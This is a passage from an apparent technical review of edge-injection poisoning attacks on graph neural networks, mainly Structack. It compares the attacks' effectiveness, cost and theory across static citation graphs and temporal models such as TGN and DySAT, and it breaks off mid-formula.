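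Citeseer is the exception, because Structack did almost no damage there, leaving accuracy at most 0.6 points below the clean figure. Random edges appeared to raise accuracy by 0.7 points, which is well within the spread between runs. Structack's gain over random is therefore still positive, but mostly because the random edges did no harm. The GCN on Citeseer is not robust to changes of this size, since PGD lowered accuracy by eight points with the same budget. The attacker apparently needed more than the graph's structure to find the damaging edges.

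The gain is largest on Polblogs, but this result is also the hardest to interpret. Structack needs $2k$ = 1,670 nodes there, and the graph has only 1,222. Some blogs must therefore have received more than one false edge, and the paper doesn't explain how the attack chose them. Selecting the nodes with the lowest centrality means little when the attack needs more nodes than the graph has. With community-based pairing, accuracy was between 75.2% and 76.5% for all five centrality measures, which is consistent with their having selected much the same blogs. The four citation networks, where the gain is between 0.8 and 2.2 points, are better evidence for the effect of low centrality.

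Hussain and colleagues describe Structack as comparable with the best attacks that use features and labels. This is true on Cora-ML, but the best version of Structack is about three points short of PGD on Cora and more than seven short on Citeseer. Structack beat PGD easily on Polblogs, but so did Metattack, and PGD was barely better there than random edges. MinMax, a variant of PGD, did worse than random edges there (85.0%) despite its access to the model, so these may not have been strong versions of the gradient-based attacks.

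DICE, a simple attack that uses the labels, is a more useful comparison. It deletes edges within classes and adds edges between them, without regard to degree. On Cora it reduced accuracy to 80.1%, only half a percentage point below the random baseline, and Structack reduced it further without using labels. Most random edges on Cora already cross classes, so using labels helps little there. On Citeseer and Pubmed, DICE reduced accuracy more than Structack did.

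### Centrality matters more than similarity

The 24 combinations let us separate the effect of which nodes are chosen from the effect of how they are paired. This table shows the gain over random, in points, from choosing low-PageRank nodes and pairing them at random, from choosing random nodes and pairing them by Katz similarity, and from doing both.

| Dataset | Low PageRank only | Low Katz similarity only | Both |
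|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 0.5 | −0.4 | 1.0 |
| Cora | 1.6 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| Cora-ML | 1.3 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| Polblogs | 0.8 | 3.4 | 7.6 |
| Pubmed | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.8 |

On the citation networks, most of the benefit comes from choosing nodes by centrality. The middle column is close to zero, so linking dissimilar nodes achieves very little if the nodes are chosen at random. On Polblogs, the pairing rule contributes more than centrality, as expected, because a good pairing rule helps far more when a graph has only two classes. The shortage of nodes on Polblogs probably contributes too, because it weakens the choice by centrality.

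In every row, the gain from combining both choices is larger than the sum of their separate gains. This fits the theoretical argument, since pairing by dissimilarity makes misleading features more likely and low degree increases their effect.

The first column comes closest to isolating the effect of low centrality, and shows gains of 0.5 to 1.6 points. Replacing PageRank with degree gives gains of 0.8 to 1.7 points. Degree and PageRank also performed about equally well in the full attack. Across the five datasets and three similarity measures, PageRank gave the lower accuracy in 11 of 15 comparisons, but never by more than 0.8 points. This is expected, since the two scores rank nodes similarly.

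On all four citation networks, choosing nodes with low degree, PageRank or betweenness reduced accuracy more than choosing nodes with low closeness or eigenvector centrality. On Cora, with random pairing, accuracy was 79.0% for PageRank, 79.6% for degree and 79.7% for betweenness. It was 80.3% for closeness and 80.5% for eigenvector centrality, hardly different from the 80.6% for random nodes. Betweenness gives results similar to degree and PageRank because a node with only one neighbour can't lie on a path between two others, so its betweenness is always zero. Nodes with low closeness or eigenvector centrality are far from the centre of the graph, but they don't necessarily have few neighbours.

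Choosing the nodes with the lowest closeness worked less well than choosing those with the lowest degree. This is some evidence that low-degree attacks don't work mainly by linking distant nodes, since closeness should then have worked at least as well as degree. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the nodes with the lowest closeness could all be in one remote part of the graph, near each other. But a node seems to make a good endpoint because it has few neighbours, as the derivation predicts, and not because it is peripheral in some broader sense.

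### Running time

Choosing edges by centrality is fast because the attacker never trains a model. The table gives minutes for each attack at the 5% rate.

| Attack | Cora | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|
| Degree + community | 0.05 | 1.7 |
| PageRank + community | 0.08 | 1.9 |
| Degree + distance | 0.10 | 8.1 |
| Degree + Katz | 1.3 | 98 |
| Betweenness + Katz | 5.1 | 379 |
| Metattack | 7.7 | unfinished after three weeks |
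| PGD | 12.1 | 1,570 |

On Pubmed, the fastest version of Structack took under two minutes, while PGD took 26 hours. Part of this gap comes from hardware, because Hussain and colleagues had to run PGD and Metattack on CPUs when neither fitted into 16 GB of graphics memory.

Most of Structack's running time is spent computing similarity or the slower centrality measures. On Pubmed, computing every node's degree took 3 seconds and PageRank took 21 seconds, but Katz similarity took 100 minutes and betweenness took more than five hours. Katz similarity also needs memory proportional to the square of the number of nodes, which came to nearly 14 GB for Pubmed's fewer than 20,000 nodes.

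The full attack would therefore scale poorly to much larger graphs. The Hungarian algorithm takes time proportional to $k^3$, so ten times as many false edges could take a thousand times as long to pair. An attacker could skip this step and pair low-degree nodes at random, which is nearly as fast as an attack can be made this way but does less damage (about half as much on Pubmed). Gradient-based attacks also need fewer computing resources than they once did. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* includes PR-BCD, an attack designed for large graphs, which searches over random blocks of possible edges instead of all of them at once. Structack's advantage over current attacks may therefore be smaller than its advantage over those of 2021.

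### Other models, larger graphs and dissimilar neighbours

All the accuracies above come from one model, the GCN, and the largest graph has 19,717 nodes. The code that Hussain and colleagues released can also use the poisoned graphs to train SGC, which is a GCN without the nonlinear functions between layers, and GAT, which uses attention. Their paper reports results only for the GCN. Results for GAT would have been especially useful because the degree argument leads to no firm prediction for attention models.

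In *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran Structack on six graphs at a 10% attack rate. They used betweenness and Katz similarity, the combination Hussain and colleagues recommend to attackers who want to stay hidden. Two of the graphs, Chameleon and Squirrel, consist of Wikipedia pages whose neighbours usually have different labels. Their homophily scores (how often neighbours share a label) are 0.24 and 0.21, compared with 0.74 to 0.87 for the other four.

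Structack could not run on Squirrel because the budget exceeded the number of edges Structack can add. Squirrel has 46,998 edges but only 2,223 nodes, so a 10% attack needs about 4,700 false edges, more than two for every node. The problem is the same as on Polblogs but more severe. A rule that gives each low-centrality node one new edge suits sparse graphs such as citation networks but runs out of nodes on dense ones.

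Jo and colleagues ran the attack on Chameleon, with 885 edges for 890 nodes, to measure how well a detector could find the false edges and how much accuracy a model regained without them. They did not set out to test whether low-centrality edges do more damage than random ones. It therefore remains open whether Structack beats the random baseline on graphs with dissimilar neighbours, though the argument for linking distant nodes is weaker there.

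Two large comparisons from 2026 do not include Structack, but they show how much the choice of victim model can matter. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* trained three kinds of GNN on graphs that Metattack had poisoned at a 20% rate. On Pubmed, with features based on word counts, the GCN lost 14.0% of its clean accuracy and GAT lost 15.5%. GraphSAGE, which samples a node's neighbours and learns how to combine their features, lost 6.1%. In its standard form, GraphSAGE also has separate weights for a node's own features, which may be why false neighbours harm it less.

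The loss also depends on the node features. When the GCN used text representations from the language model E5-Large, its loss fell from 14.0% to 9.0% on Pubmed and from 7.9% to 4.5% on Cora. Results varied with other language models. On Pubmed, the loss fell to 7.5% with representations from ModernBert but rose to 16.9% with those from LLaMA-2. The citation networks in the Structack experiments use word-based features. With better text features, a node's own content might outweigh one false neighbour more often, and a gain of two points could shrink.

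The attack most similar to Structack in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* is a targeted attack that needs little computation and changes edges to nodes selected by their degree and features. With one changed edge per target on Cora, it made a GCN misclassify 15.5% of targets after retraining, compared with 29% to 33% for the other six attacks, which are more elaborate. Against GNNGuard, a GNN designed to resist such attacks, all seven methods fell to between 7% and 10%. The simple degree-based method nearly matched the others there, mainly because none of them worked well. The benchmark also found that the way the victim is trained could change conclusions about which attacks are effective, which is a reason to be cautious about gains as small as Structack's on the citation networks.

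Every result here is for node classification. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* argues that robustness findings for this task "naturally generalize" to others, because all GNNs combine features from neighbours in similar ways. But in link prediction, a false edge also gives the model a wrong label to learn, which this argument doesn't cover. The degree argument doesn't imply that wrong labels for low-degree nodes do more damage than wrong labels for other nodes.

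## Which nodes other static attacks choose, and which are easiest to fool

Every edge that Structack adds joins two low-centrality nodes, so its results don't separate two possible effects. Low-degree nodes may be easy victims, meaning that a false edge readily changes the model's prediction for them. They may also be effective endpoints, so that linking a victim to one does more harm than linking it to some other node. Targeted attacks can separate these effects because the experimenter picks the victim and the attack picks what to link it to.

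### Low-degree nodes are easy victims

*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* reports misclassification rates by the target's degree. The figures below are averages over three attacks (Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD) on four standard GNNs trained on clean graphs. The models classified every target correctly before the attack.

| Target's degree | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 84% |
| 2 | 84% | 83% |
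| 4 | 65% | 60% |
| 8 | 50% | 26% |
| 12 | 47% | 19% |
| 14 | 6% | 0% |
| 15 | 18% | 1% |

The rate falls steeply but not smoothly. On Cora it drops to 29% at degree 9 and rises back to 47% at degree 12. Few Cora papers have that many links, and the standard deviations in this range reach 47 points, so most of the fluctuations are probably noise.

Some of the gap between low and high degrees comes from the budget, because the benchmark allows one to five changed edges per target, whatever the target's degree. One false edge makes up half the neighbourhood of a node that had one neighbour, but only a fifteenth for a node that had 14. *GUARD* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) instead allowed as many changes as the target had neighbours. On one of its datasets, a Reddit social graph where nodes have about 100 neighbours on average and only 3% have two or fewer, a gradient-based attack called SGA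 cut a GCN's accuracy from 92.7% to 3.1%. So well-connected nodes can resist a few false edges, but not a number proportional to their degree. An attacker with a limited total budget still has good reason to prefer low-degree targets, since each one takes fewer edges to fool.

Low-degree nodes are also easier to fool with attacks that change features. In the benchmark, these versions of the attacks succeeded on 95% of low-degree targets and 12% of high-degree ones. A node with few neighbours depends heavily on each of its inputs, including its own features. In one GCN layer, those features have a weight of 1/2 at degree 1 and 1/15 at degree 14.

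Because of these differences, published attack scores depend on how the targets are chosen. The usual method, from Zügner and colleagues, selects 40 correctly classified nodes: the ten with the largest margin (the right class's lead over the strongest wrong class), the ten with the smallest, and 20 at random. The benchmark selects 50, ten each by highest degree, lowest degree, largest margin, smallest margin and at random. Using the benchmark's selection instead of the usual one lowers the misclassification rate by 9.8 percentage points on average. The drop is about 7 points on Cora, 7.5 on Citeseer and 15 on PubMed, and it is 26 points in one case, PR-BCD against a GCN on PubMed with three changes per target.

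Scores fall when the new method of choosing targets adds the lowest-degree and highest-degree nodes, mainly because of the ten highest-degree ones. Attacks on undefended models succeeded on only 5% to 28% of the high-degree targets. The low-degree nodes change little, because random draws from a citation network already land mostly on nodes with few links. Li and colleagues found that 63% of PubMed's nodes have degree 2 or less. Older results for targeted attacks are therefore largely about poorly connected nodes.

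### Which endpoints gradient-based attacks choose

The evidence on endpoints is weaker. Li and colleagues ran SGA and two other gradient-based attacks, FGA and IG-FGSM, on Cora and PubMed. They attacked one test node at a time and counted how often the attacks chose each of the remaining nodes as the other end of a false edge. Fifty nodes accounted for nearly 90% of the selections on Cora and nearly 80% on PubMed. Most of the 500 most frequently chosen nodes had degree 2 or less.

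That majority should be compared with the share of low-degree nodes in the whole graph. In the version of Cora that Li and colleagues used, 36% of all nodes have degree 2 or less, so a majority there suggests a real preference. On PubMed the figure is 63%, so even random endpoints would mostly have low degree. Li and colleagues found the pattern stronger on PubMed, but low-degree nodes are also more common there. The sample of 500 is also a poor guide to the edges the attacks added, since 450 of those nodes together account for only about a tenth of the selections on Cora.

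Li and colleagues also derived why such a preference should exist. Take a one-layer GCN and a target $u$ whose true class is $y$. Let $p_{u,c}$ be the probability that the model gives class $c$ for $u$, and let $s_{w,c}$ be the score that node $w$'s own features give to class $c$. A gradient-based attack adds the edge with the largest gradient, meaning the one that would raise the model's loss fastest. Leaving out terms that are the same for every candidate $w$, it looks for the largest value of

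$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_w}} \Big( \sum_c p_{u,c}\, s_{w,c} - s_{w,y} \Big)$$

The bracket is large when $w$'s features favour a wrong class to which the model already gives some probability. The factor in front is the degree normalisation, which is 0.71 for a node of degree 1 and 0.35 for a node of degree 7. The bracket for the degree-7 node must therefore be more than twice as large for its product with this factor to be larger.

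Features therefore matter as well as degree, so low degree alone doesn't identify the endpoints that attacks choose. When Li and colleagues deleted the targets' edges to PubMed's 500 lowest-degree nodes, accuracy did not recover at all under three of four attacks. PubMed has more than 12,000 nodes of degree 2 or less, and the attacks evidently used nodes outside those 500.

The gradient also exaggerates the advantage of low degree, because it uses $w$'s degree before the new edge is added, and the edge raises that degree by one. For a node with one neighbour, the factor falls from 0.71 to 0.58, so the gradient overstates it by 22%. For a node with 50 neighbours, the error is 1%. Li and colleagues say their result still holds for deeper GCNs once the weight matrices are multiplied together. That argument leaves out the features that $w$ passes on from its own neighbours, which can make up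 for a hub's smaller weight.

Li and colleagues' attacks also differ from Structack in starting from a clean graph for each target, so they could use the same endpoint hundreds of times without raising its degree each time. An attacker who poisons a single graph cannot do this. If a node with one neighbour receives 20 false edges, its weight at a victim that also started with one neighbour is 0.123, compared with 0.333 after only one false edge. Structack avoids this loss by spreading the edges over many endpoints.

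*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* has some evidence for linking targets to high-degree nodes instead of low-degree ones. Its simple attack, which does this, did more damage than a purely random attack in 84% of settings, by about five points on average. The simple attack sometimes deletes an edge instead, chosen by a rule, so linking to high-degree nodes may not explain the whole advantage. But a version that only adds edges also beat the random attack, and in many settings it beat the full version.

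Both sets of results are compatible with the earlier two-layer calculation, in which an endpoint's degree had little effect on a given victim. Whether the endpoint's features are misleading should matter much more. The main reason to choose low-degree endpoints in an untargeted attack is therefore still that each endpoint is also a victim.

### Attacks on whole graphs

Wan, Kenlay and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation*, attacked models that give one label to an entire graph, such as whether a molecule inhibits HIV replication. This task has no victim node, so the attacker can choose both ends of an edge. The attack queries the model with altered graphs, fits a simple regression to predict how close each alteration comes to changing the label, and uses the regression to decide what to try next. It doesn't use gradients or degree. It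 chooses edge changes one at a time until the label changes or it runs out of queries.

Nothing in this method's design favours low-degree nodes, so a tendency to choose them would be informative. But the search creates new candidates by keeping one end of a promising edge and replacing the other, so it explores some nodes much more thoroughly than others. Wan and colleagues looked for structural patterns in the successful attacks, and any such pattern reflects this search as well as the classifier's weaknesses.

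The degree argument also applies only to classifiers that normalise by degree, so the study is at best indirect evidence for low-degree endpoints in node classification.

### A feature attack with a limit on degree

*Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* bars the attacker from the top 10% of nodes by degree (30% in a stricter version), so it is easy to mistake for a low-degree attack. The restriction is meant to be realistic, since someone with a few bot accounts on a social network is unlikely to control a celebrity's account.

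The attack adds no edges. It picks 1% of the nodes and adds the same noise to the features of each, changing 2% of the features. It scores each permitted node by how many random walkers would be expected to finish there if one started at each node in the graph and all took the same fixed number of steps. This score resembles PageRank, and the attack picks the *highest*-scoring nodes. A corrected version avoids choosing nodes that would affect the same targets.

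The table gives a GCN's accuracy in percent after the attack, with the top 10% of nodes off limits.

| Nodes altered | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 75.1 | 85.7 |
| Random | 81.3 | 71.3 | 82.0 |
| Highest PageRank | 79.4 | 70.1 | 80.3 |
| Highest degree | 78.2 | 67.5 | 78.9 |
| Highest corrected score | 78.5 | 65.1 | 77.3 |

Choosing the highest-degree permitted nodes did more damage than choosing at random in all 18 combinations of dataset, model and limit. The stricter limit also weakened the attack. With the top 30% of nodes off limits, accuracy on Cora was 82.6% after random choice and 80.7% after highest-degree choice. The results support the idea that an attacker can find damaging nodes from the graph's structure, even without access to hubs. They don't support choosing low-degree nodes, and they suggest that higher-degree nodes are better targets for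 this kind of attack.

This is consistent with the results for false edges, which bring misleading features into a node. Altered features instead spread outwards along existing edges, which favours hubs because they have more total influence.

Against JK-Net, a seven-layer GNN that combines the outputs of all its layers, altering high-PageRank nodes did less damage than altering random ones in 10 of 12 settings. Among nodes with a similar degree, PageRank is highest for those whose neighbours have few other links, so they probably influence a small, poorly connected group. The experiment did not test low-PageRank nodes, so it does not show whether altering them does more damage.

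In their 2021 follow-up, Ma and colleagues kept the 1% budget and both limits on degree. They used GCNs they had trained themselves to estimate which features to change, which made the attack more strictly black-box.

### Whether the right answer stays the same

All these misclassification rates are based on the assumption that an attack leaves the correct label unchanged. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) questioned this in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*. If a node has one neighbour and the attacker adds another from a different class, the edges no longer favour either class. Even the best possible classifier might then change its answer, so a GNN that does the same has not obviously made a mistake.

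To measure how often this happens, Gosch and colleagues generated graphs from a known random process, so they could calculate each node's most likely class exactly. Each graph had 1,000 nodes in two classes. Two nodes had a 0.63% chance of a link if they shared a class and 0.15% if they did not, which gives each node about as many links on average as in Cora. The features of the two classes followed overlapping bell curves whose centres were $K$ standard deviations apart, so a larger $K$ means more informative features. The researchers then linked test nodes to nodes of the other class. The table shows how often this changed a test node's most likely class.

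| False edges at the node | $K$ = 0.5 | $K$ = 1 | $K$ = 2 | $K$ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2% | 9.1% | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 31.2% | 25.7% | 14.1% | 6.2% |
| 3 | 53.8% | 46.8% | 28.8% | 14.3% |
| Degree + 2 | 100% | 99.4% | 80.5% | 51.7% |

The first row is the most relevant to Structack, which usually gives each chosen node one false edge. Its 9% rate is an average over nodes of all degrees, but we can estimate the rate for the lowest degree from the same random process. A link to a class is 0.63/0.15 = 4.2 times as likely if the node belongs to that class. If a node has one neighbour, from its own class, and $K$ = 1, the edge favours the right class by 4.2 to 1 before the attack. Afterwards the two edges cancel, so only the features distinguish the classes, and the most likely class changes in about 28% of cases. For a node with four neighbours from its own class, the edges still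 favour the right class by 74 to 1 after the attack, and the most likely class practically never changes.

The objection is strongest for the nodes that a low-degree attack selects. Comparing the attack with a random baseline doesn't remove it, because random edges more often end at nodes whose most likely class is well supported by the evidence. Some of Structack's advantage over random edges could therefore come from making the evidence ambiguous, which would make classification harder for any model, rather than from a weakness specific to GCNs.

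Gosch and colleagues qualified their own objection, noting that the same small changes that sometimes alter the most likely class also produce genuine adversarial examples, where the GNN's answer changes but the most likely class does not. Correcting for changed labels left the ranking of models by robustness the same under strong attacks but could change it considerably under weak ones.

They also found that GNNs make the opposite mistake, keeping a prediction after the evidence has come to favour another class. With $K$ = 0.5 and a budget equal to the node's degree, 30% of a GCN's measured robustness was of this kind. On Cora-ML, it took more than ten changes to alter a GCN's prediction for the median degree-1 node. This contrasts with the benchmark's 88%, but the attacks were very different. Gosch and colleagues deliberately linked each target to nodes of another class with *similar* features,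 while the benchmark's attacks searched for the most damaging changes. A low-degree node is therefore easy to fool mainly when its new neighbour is misleading.

Structack doesn't use node features, so it should fall between these extremes, and its results on Cora suggest that it does. About 400 of the 506 papers it linked would have been in the test set, where it caused about 100 extra errors. Even if all of those errors were on linked papers, about three quarters of the linked test papers kept their predictions.

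A second reply is that a false edge doesn't change a node's actual label. A genetics paper is still about genetics after someone invents a citation linking it to a physics paper. Gosch and colleagues instead define the right label by what the graph implies about a node, so by their standard a false edge can change it. But people who use the predictions need the actual label, so the drop in accuracy is a loss to them even if a perfect classifier's accuracy would have dropped too. The objection does limit what we can conclude about GNNs from the drop, because where the false edge has changed the most likely class, a better classifier could recover the actual label only by recognising that the edge is false.

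## How temporal models use edges, and what that predicts

On static graphs, the argument for linking low-degree nodes starts from the GCN's degree normalisation, which gives a large weight to an edge between two nodes with few neighbours. None of the four temporal models that Lee and colleagues attacked (TGAT, JODIE, TGN and DySAT) has this normalisation. Whether such links should still do more harm than random ones depends on how each model uses past interactions. The predictions below are based on the models' designs, not on attack results.

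### Four ways to use past interactions

Xu, Ruan and colleagues (2020), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Temporal Graphs*, introduced TGAT, which computes a node's representation at time $t$ from its interactions before $t$. For each interaction, TGAT takes the neighbour's features, the edge's features and an encoding of how long ago the interaction happened. A learned function gives interaction $j$ a score $s_j$, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

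$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

TGAT adds up the neighbours' information using these weights, and a small neural network combines the sum with the node's own features. A second layer brings in the neighbours' neighbours. Long histories would make this slow, so TGAT uses only a sample drawn uniformly from all the node's past interactions.

By contrast, JODIE, which Kumar and colleagues introduced with the Wikipedia dataset, stores a list of numbers for each node, called the node's memory. It predicts from this memory without looking at the node's neighbours again. When someone edits a page, a recurrent network computes the editor's new memory from the old one, the page's memory, the features of the edit and the time since the editor's previous edit. A second recurrent network updates the page's memory in the same way. Before predicting the editor's next page, JODIE adjusts the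 editor's memory for the time since its last update.

*Temporal Graph Networks for Deep Learning on Dynamic Graphs* (Rossi, Chamberlain and colleagues, 2020) describes TGN, which has both a memory for each node and attention over its neighbours. Each node's memory starts at zero and changes after every interaction, even after training. To make a prediction, TGN applies one layer of attention to the node's ten most recent interactions, using the neighbours' memories as their features. It uses attention because a node's memory becomes outdated while the node is inactive. If a user returns after a month, their memory is a month old, but some of their neighbours have probably been active since. One layer is enough because each neighbour's memory already contains information about the nodes that neighbour has interacted with. For the same reason, a false edge can affect nodes two or more steps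 away.

DySAT, from *Dynamic Graph Representation Learning via Self-Attention Networks* (Sankar, Wu and colleagues, 2018), represents a temporal graph as a series of snapshots. It applies attention to a node's neighbours within each snapshot to produce one representation per snapshot, then applies attention across the node's series of representations. Sankar and colleagues trained it to give similar representations to nodes that occur together on short random walks. Lee and colleagues ran it, like the other three models, in the framework from *TGL* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2022), which uses the edges themselves as training labels. The framework defines snapshots by counting backwards from the time of each prediction, rather than by fixed dates.

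### A false edge's share of the attention

Suppose all the scores are equal, so attention is a plain average. If a node has had one real interaction and the attacker adds a false one, the false one gets half the weight. At a busy node, TGN averages ten interactions, so the false one gets a tenth of the weight.

The degree of the node at the other end of the edge makes no difference, as with any plain average. Linking low-degree pairs should still have the largest effect on any single prediction, but only because low-degree nodes are themselves easy to attack.

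Equal attention is a fair approximation on some datasets. Xu and colleagues tested a version of TGAT with all the attention weights set equal. Its average precision, a score for telling real edges from false ones, was 93.5% on Wikipedia, compared with 95.3% for the normal version. The gap was wider on a dataset of grocery purchases, at 81.9% against 86.3%. The normal version learned to give less weight to older interactions and more to neighbours that came up repeatedly. A false partner usually comes up once, so a trained model may give it less than an equal share. If it got a quarter of the weight of a real interaction, its share would fall from 1/2 to 1/5 at a node with one real interaction, and from 1/10 to 1/37 at a node with nine.

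As on static graphs, the false partner also has to be misleading. But if a temporal dataset has no node or edge features, TGAT can distinguish neighbours only by the timing of interactions, so it hardly matters who the false partner is. Three of the four datasets that Lee and colleagues used have no edge features: MOOC (students' activity in online courses), UCI (messages between students) and Bitcoin-OTC (trust ratings between traders). TGN and JODIE can still distinguish neighbours by their memories. But a newcomer's memory starts at zero and has had few updates, so a newcomer may mislead the model less than an established node would.

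### How long the harm lasts, and how much it counts

In TGN, a false edge drops out of a node's sample after ten later interactions, which may happen within hours for a busy node and never for a rarely active one. Pal and colleagues similarly argue that past changes to a temporal graph quickly lose influence as new edges arrive. With uniform sampling, as in TGAT, the false edge can always be sampled, but its expected share of the sample shrinks as the history grows.

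This seems to favour rarely active nodes. But the MRR is an average over test edges, so a node counts once for each of its later interactions, which favours active nodes. To see how the two effects balance, suppose a node has $k$ real interactions before the false edge and $k$ after it. The table gives the false edge's share of the attention at the first later prediction, and the sum of its shares over all $k$ later predictions.

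| $k$ | First share, ten most recent | Sum, ten most recent | First share, uniform | Sum, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.69 |

The least active node has the largest share at a single prediction but the smallest sum. With uniform sampling, the sum barely depends on $k$ and approaches $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. So if future activity is proportional to past activity, low-degree endpoints should lose much of their advantage in the overall MRR.

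They need not lose all of it. A false edge that carries half the weight in one prediction is more likely to push the true answer down the ranking than a false edge that carries a tenth of the weight in each of ten predictions is to do so in any of them. Some nodes with short histories are also about to become busy. If a node has one interaction before the false edge and ten after it, the false edge's weights under most-recent sampling sum to 2.03, about twice the sum for an established node. The best endpoints for the attacker should therefore be new users who stay active, rather than users who have nearly stopped interacting.

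This cancelling doesn't happen in node classification, where every test node counts once, however many neighbours it has. It comes from the link-prediction task rather than the timestamps, so it would also happen in a link-prediction test on a static graph.

The balance also depends on which period the attacker can poison. If the attacker adds false edges only to the training period, as in Pal and colleagues, most false edges at busy nodes will have left TGN's sample before testing begins. At a rarely active node, a false edge can still be in the sample for the first test prediction. Linking low-activity nodes should therefore work relatively better when the attacker can't poison the test period, at least for harm that comes through the model's input. Harm to the learned weights lasts whether the nodes are busy or rarely active.

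### Corrupted memory

Degree should matter less for a memory than for attention. As a rough model, suppose each interaction replaces half of a node's memory with new content. One false interaction then makes 50% of an established node's memory false. At a node with one earlier interaction, false content makes up 67% of what is stored, because the memory started empty. These shares are much closer than the 10% and 50% for attention, and three more real interactions reduce both to about 6%. Real recurrent networks learn how much to replace, and may replace different parts of the memory at different rates, but their update rules contain no term for the number of neighbours.

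A rarely active node keeps a corrupted memory for longer than a busy one. But in this rough model, both recover after the same number of interactions, so the corruption affects just as many predictions of each node's own interactions. The extra time mainly affects predictions for other nodes. If a dormant user is among someone's ten most recent neighbours, TGN uses the dormant user's corrupted memory every time it makes a prediction for that person.

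The memory models TGN and JODIE both use the time since a node's last interaction as an input, which favours attacks on rarely active nodes. If an editor returns after 20 days and the attacker added a false edit yesterday, the input is one day instead of 20. For an editor who is active every few minutes, the false edit changes the elapsed time by minutes at most.

The other detail is that models process interactions in batches to save time. *Towards Ideal Temporal Graph Neural Networks* (2024) notes that implementations usually reduce a node's interactions within a batch to their mean or to the last one. Rossi and colleagues kept the last one in their standard version. With that method, a false edge at a busy node has no direct effect on the node's memory if a real interaction follows in the same batch. At a rarely active node, the false edge is usually the only interaction in the batch,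 so it does update the memory. Lee and colleagues used batches of 600 interactions, three times as many as Rossi and colleagues, so real interactions could replace false edges fairly often at popular pages.

Both details depend on how often a node interacts, not on how many different neighbours it has. JODIE has no attention over neighbours, so the number of neighbours should make almost no difference when JODIE is the model under attack.

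### Short snapshots

Lee and colleagues set DySAT's snapshots to 10,000 seconds (2.8 hours) on every dataset except Bitcoin-OTC, where they used 100,000 seconds. The month of Wikipedia data spans about 270 snapshots. An average editor makes 19 edits in that month and an average page receives 157, so even pages average fewer than one edit per snapshot, though edits tend to come in bursts. Almost every node therefore has few neighbours within a snapshot, and a false edge may get half or all of a node's attention weight in that snapshot, whatever the node's overall degree.

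A false edge also loses its effect quickly in DySAT. The model covers only a limited number of snapshots, so the edge has no effect through the input if the node's next interaction comes after those snapshots have passed. This is most likely for rarely active nodes. Choosing nodes with few neighbours so far should therefore bring little benefit against DySAT, and could even weaken the attack by picking nodes that don't interact again in time.

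### False edges as wrong answers

These calculations treat the false edge only as an input, but in link prediction it is also a training label. The loss given by Lee and colleagues includes $-\ln \hat y$ for each edge in the training data, real or false, where $\hat y$ is the model's estimated probability of that edge. A real edge with an estimated probability of 0.9 adds 0.105 to the loss, while a false edge with an estimated probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, about 44 times as much. Implausible false edges can therefore strongly affect training.

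The number of wrong labels is the same whichever endpoints the attacker chooses. All nodes share the learned weights, so a wrong label at one node can harm predictions everywhere. Random false edges should therefore do much of the same damage, which leaves the attacker less to gain by linking low-degree nodes.

Edges between low-degree nodes might be somewhat more effective as labels if the model has learned that active or popular nodes attract more links. Such edges would then be less plausible than random ones, and would teach the model to ignore popularity, which is a useful signal in some data. Fei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Temporal Link Prediction through Structural Proximity* that ranking destinations by their activity beat rules based on a pair's own history on three datasets (GoogleLocal, YouTube and Flickr). On Wikipedia, where people mostly return to the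 same page, a pair's own history is probably more useful.

### Three meanings of "low-degree"

This example compares three Wikipedia editors at the same moment. Carla has edited one page 50 times, most recently this morning. Dan joined an hour ago and has made one edit. Emil edited 12 pages once each and has been away for three weeks.

| Editor | Different pages so far | Edits so far | Different pages this week | Share of a new false edge in TGN's sample |
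|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 1 | 50 | 1 | 1/10 |
| Dan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Emil | 12 | 12 | 0 | 1/10 |

An attacker who counts all neighbours so far would pick Carla and Dan. One who counts interactions would pick Dan, then Emil, and one who counts only this week's neighbours would start with Emil. Lee and colleagues used the first count. Before each injection, they built a plain graph from all the edges so far and counted each node's neighbours in it, which gives Carla and Dan equal scores.

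A false edge gets five times as much attention at Dan as at Carla. Zhou and colleagues point out that a neighbour with several interactions can appear in the sample several times, with different timestamps. Carla's page fills all ten places in her sample before the attack and nine after it. For attention models, the number of interactions is therefore a better guide to an easy victim than the number of neighbours. For the memory models, a long gap since the last interaction helps the attacker, which suggests Emil as the victim. DySAT depends on recent neighbours.

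On a graph where edges rarely repeat, the first two definitions nearly agree. On Wikipedia they differ a great deal, because the edits involve only 18,257 different editor–page pairs. The average editor made 19 edits but edited only 2.2 pages. Most editors are therefore low-degree by the first definition, including many with enough edits to fill TGN's sample. A randomly chosen editor would usually have low degree too, so the attack and the random baseline may choose fairly similar editors.

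### Temporal PageRank

PageRank has the same ambiguity. Lee and colleagues computed ordinary PageRank on their plain graph, which ignores the order of the edges. Pal and colleagues used temporal PageRank, which Rozenshtein and Gionis introduced in 2016. Its random walker can only move forward in time, so after arriving at a node at 10:00 it can leave only through a later interaction.

If $\alpha$ is the probability of continuing at each step, the score of node $u$ at time $t$ is

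$$r(u,t) = \sum_{v} \sum_{k \ge 0} (1-\alpha)\,\alpha^k \; P_k(v \to u \mid t)$$

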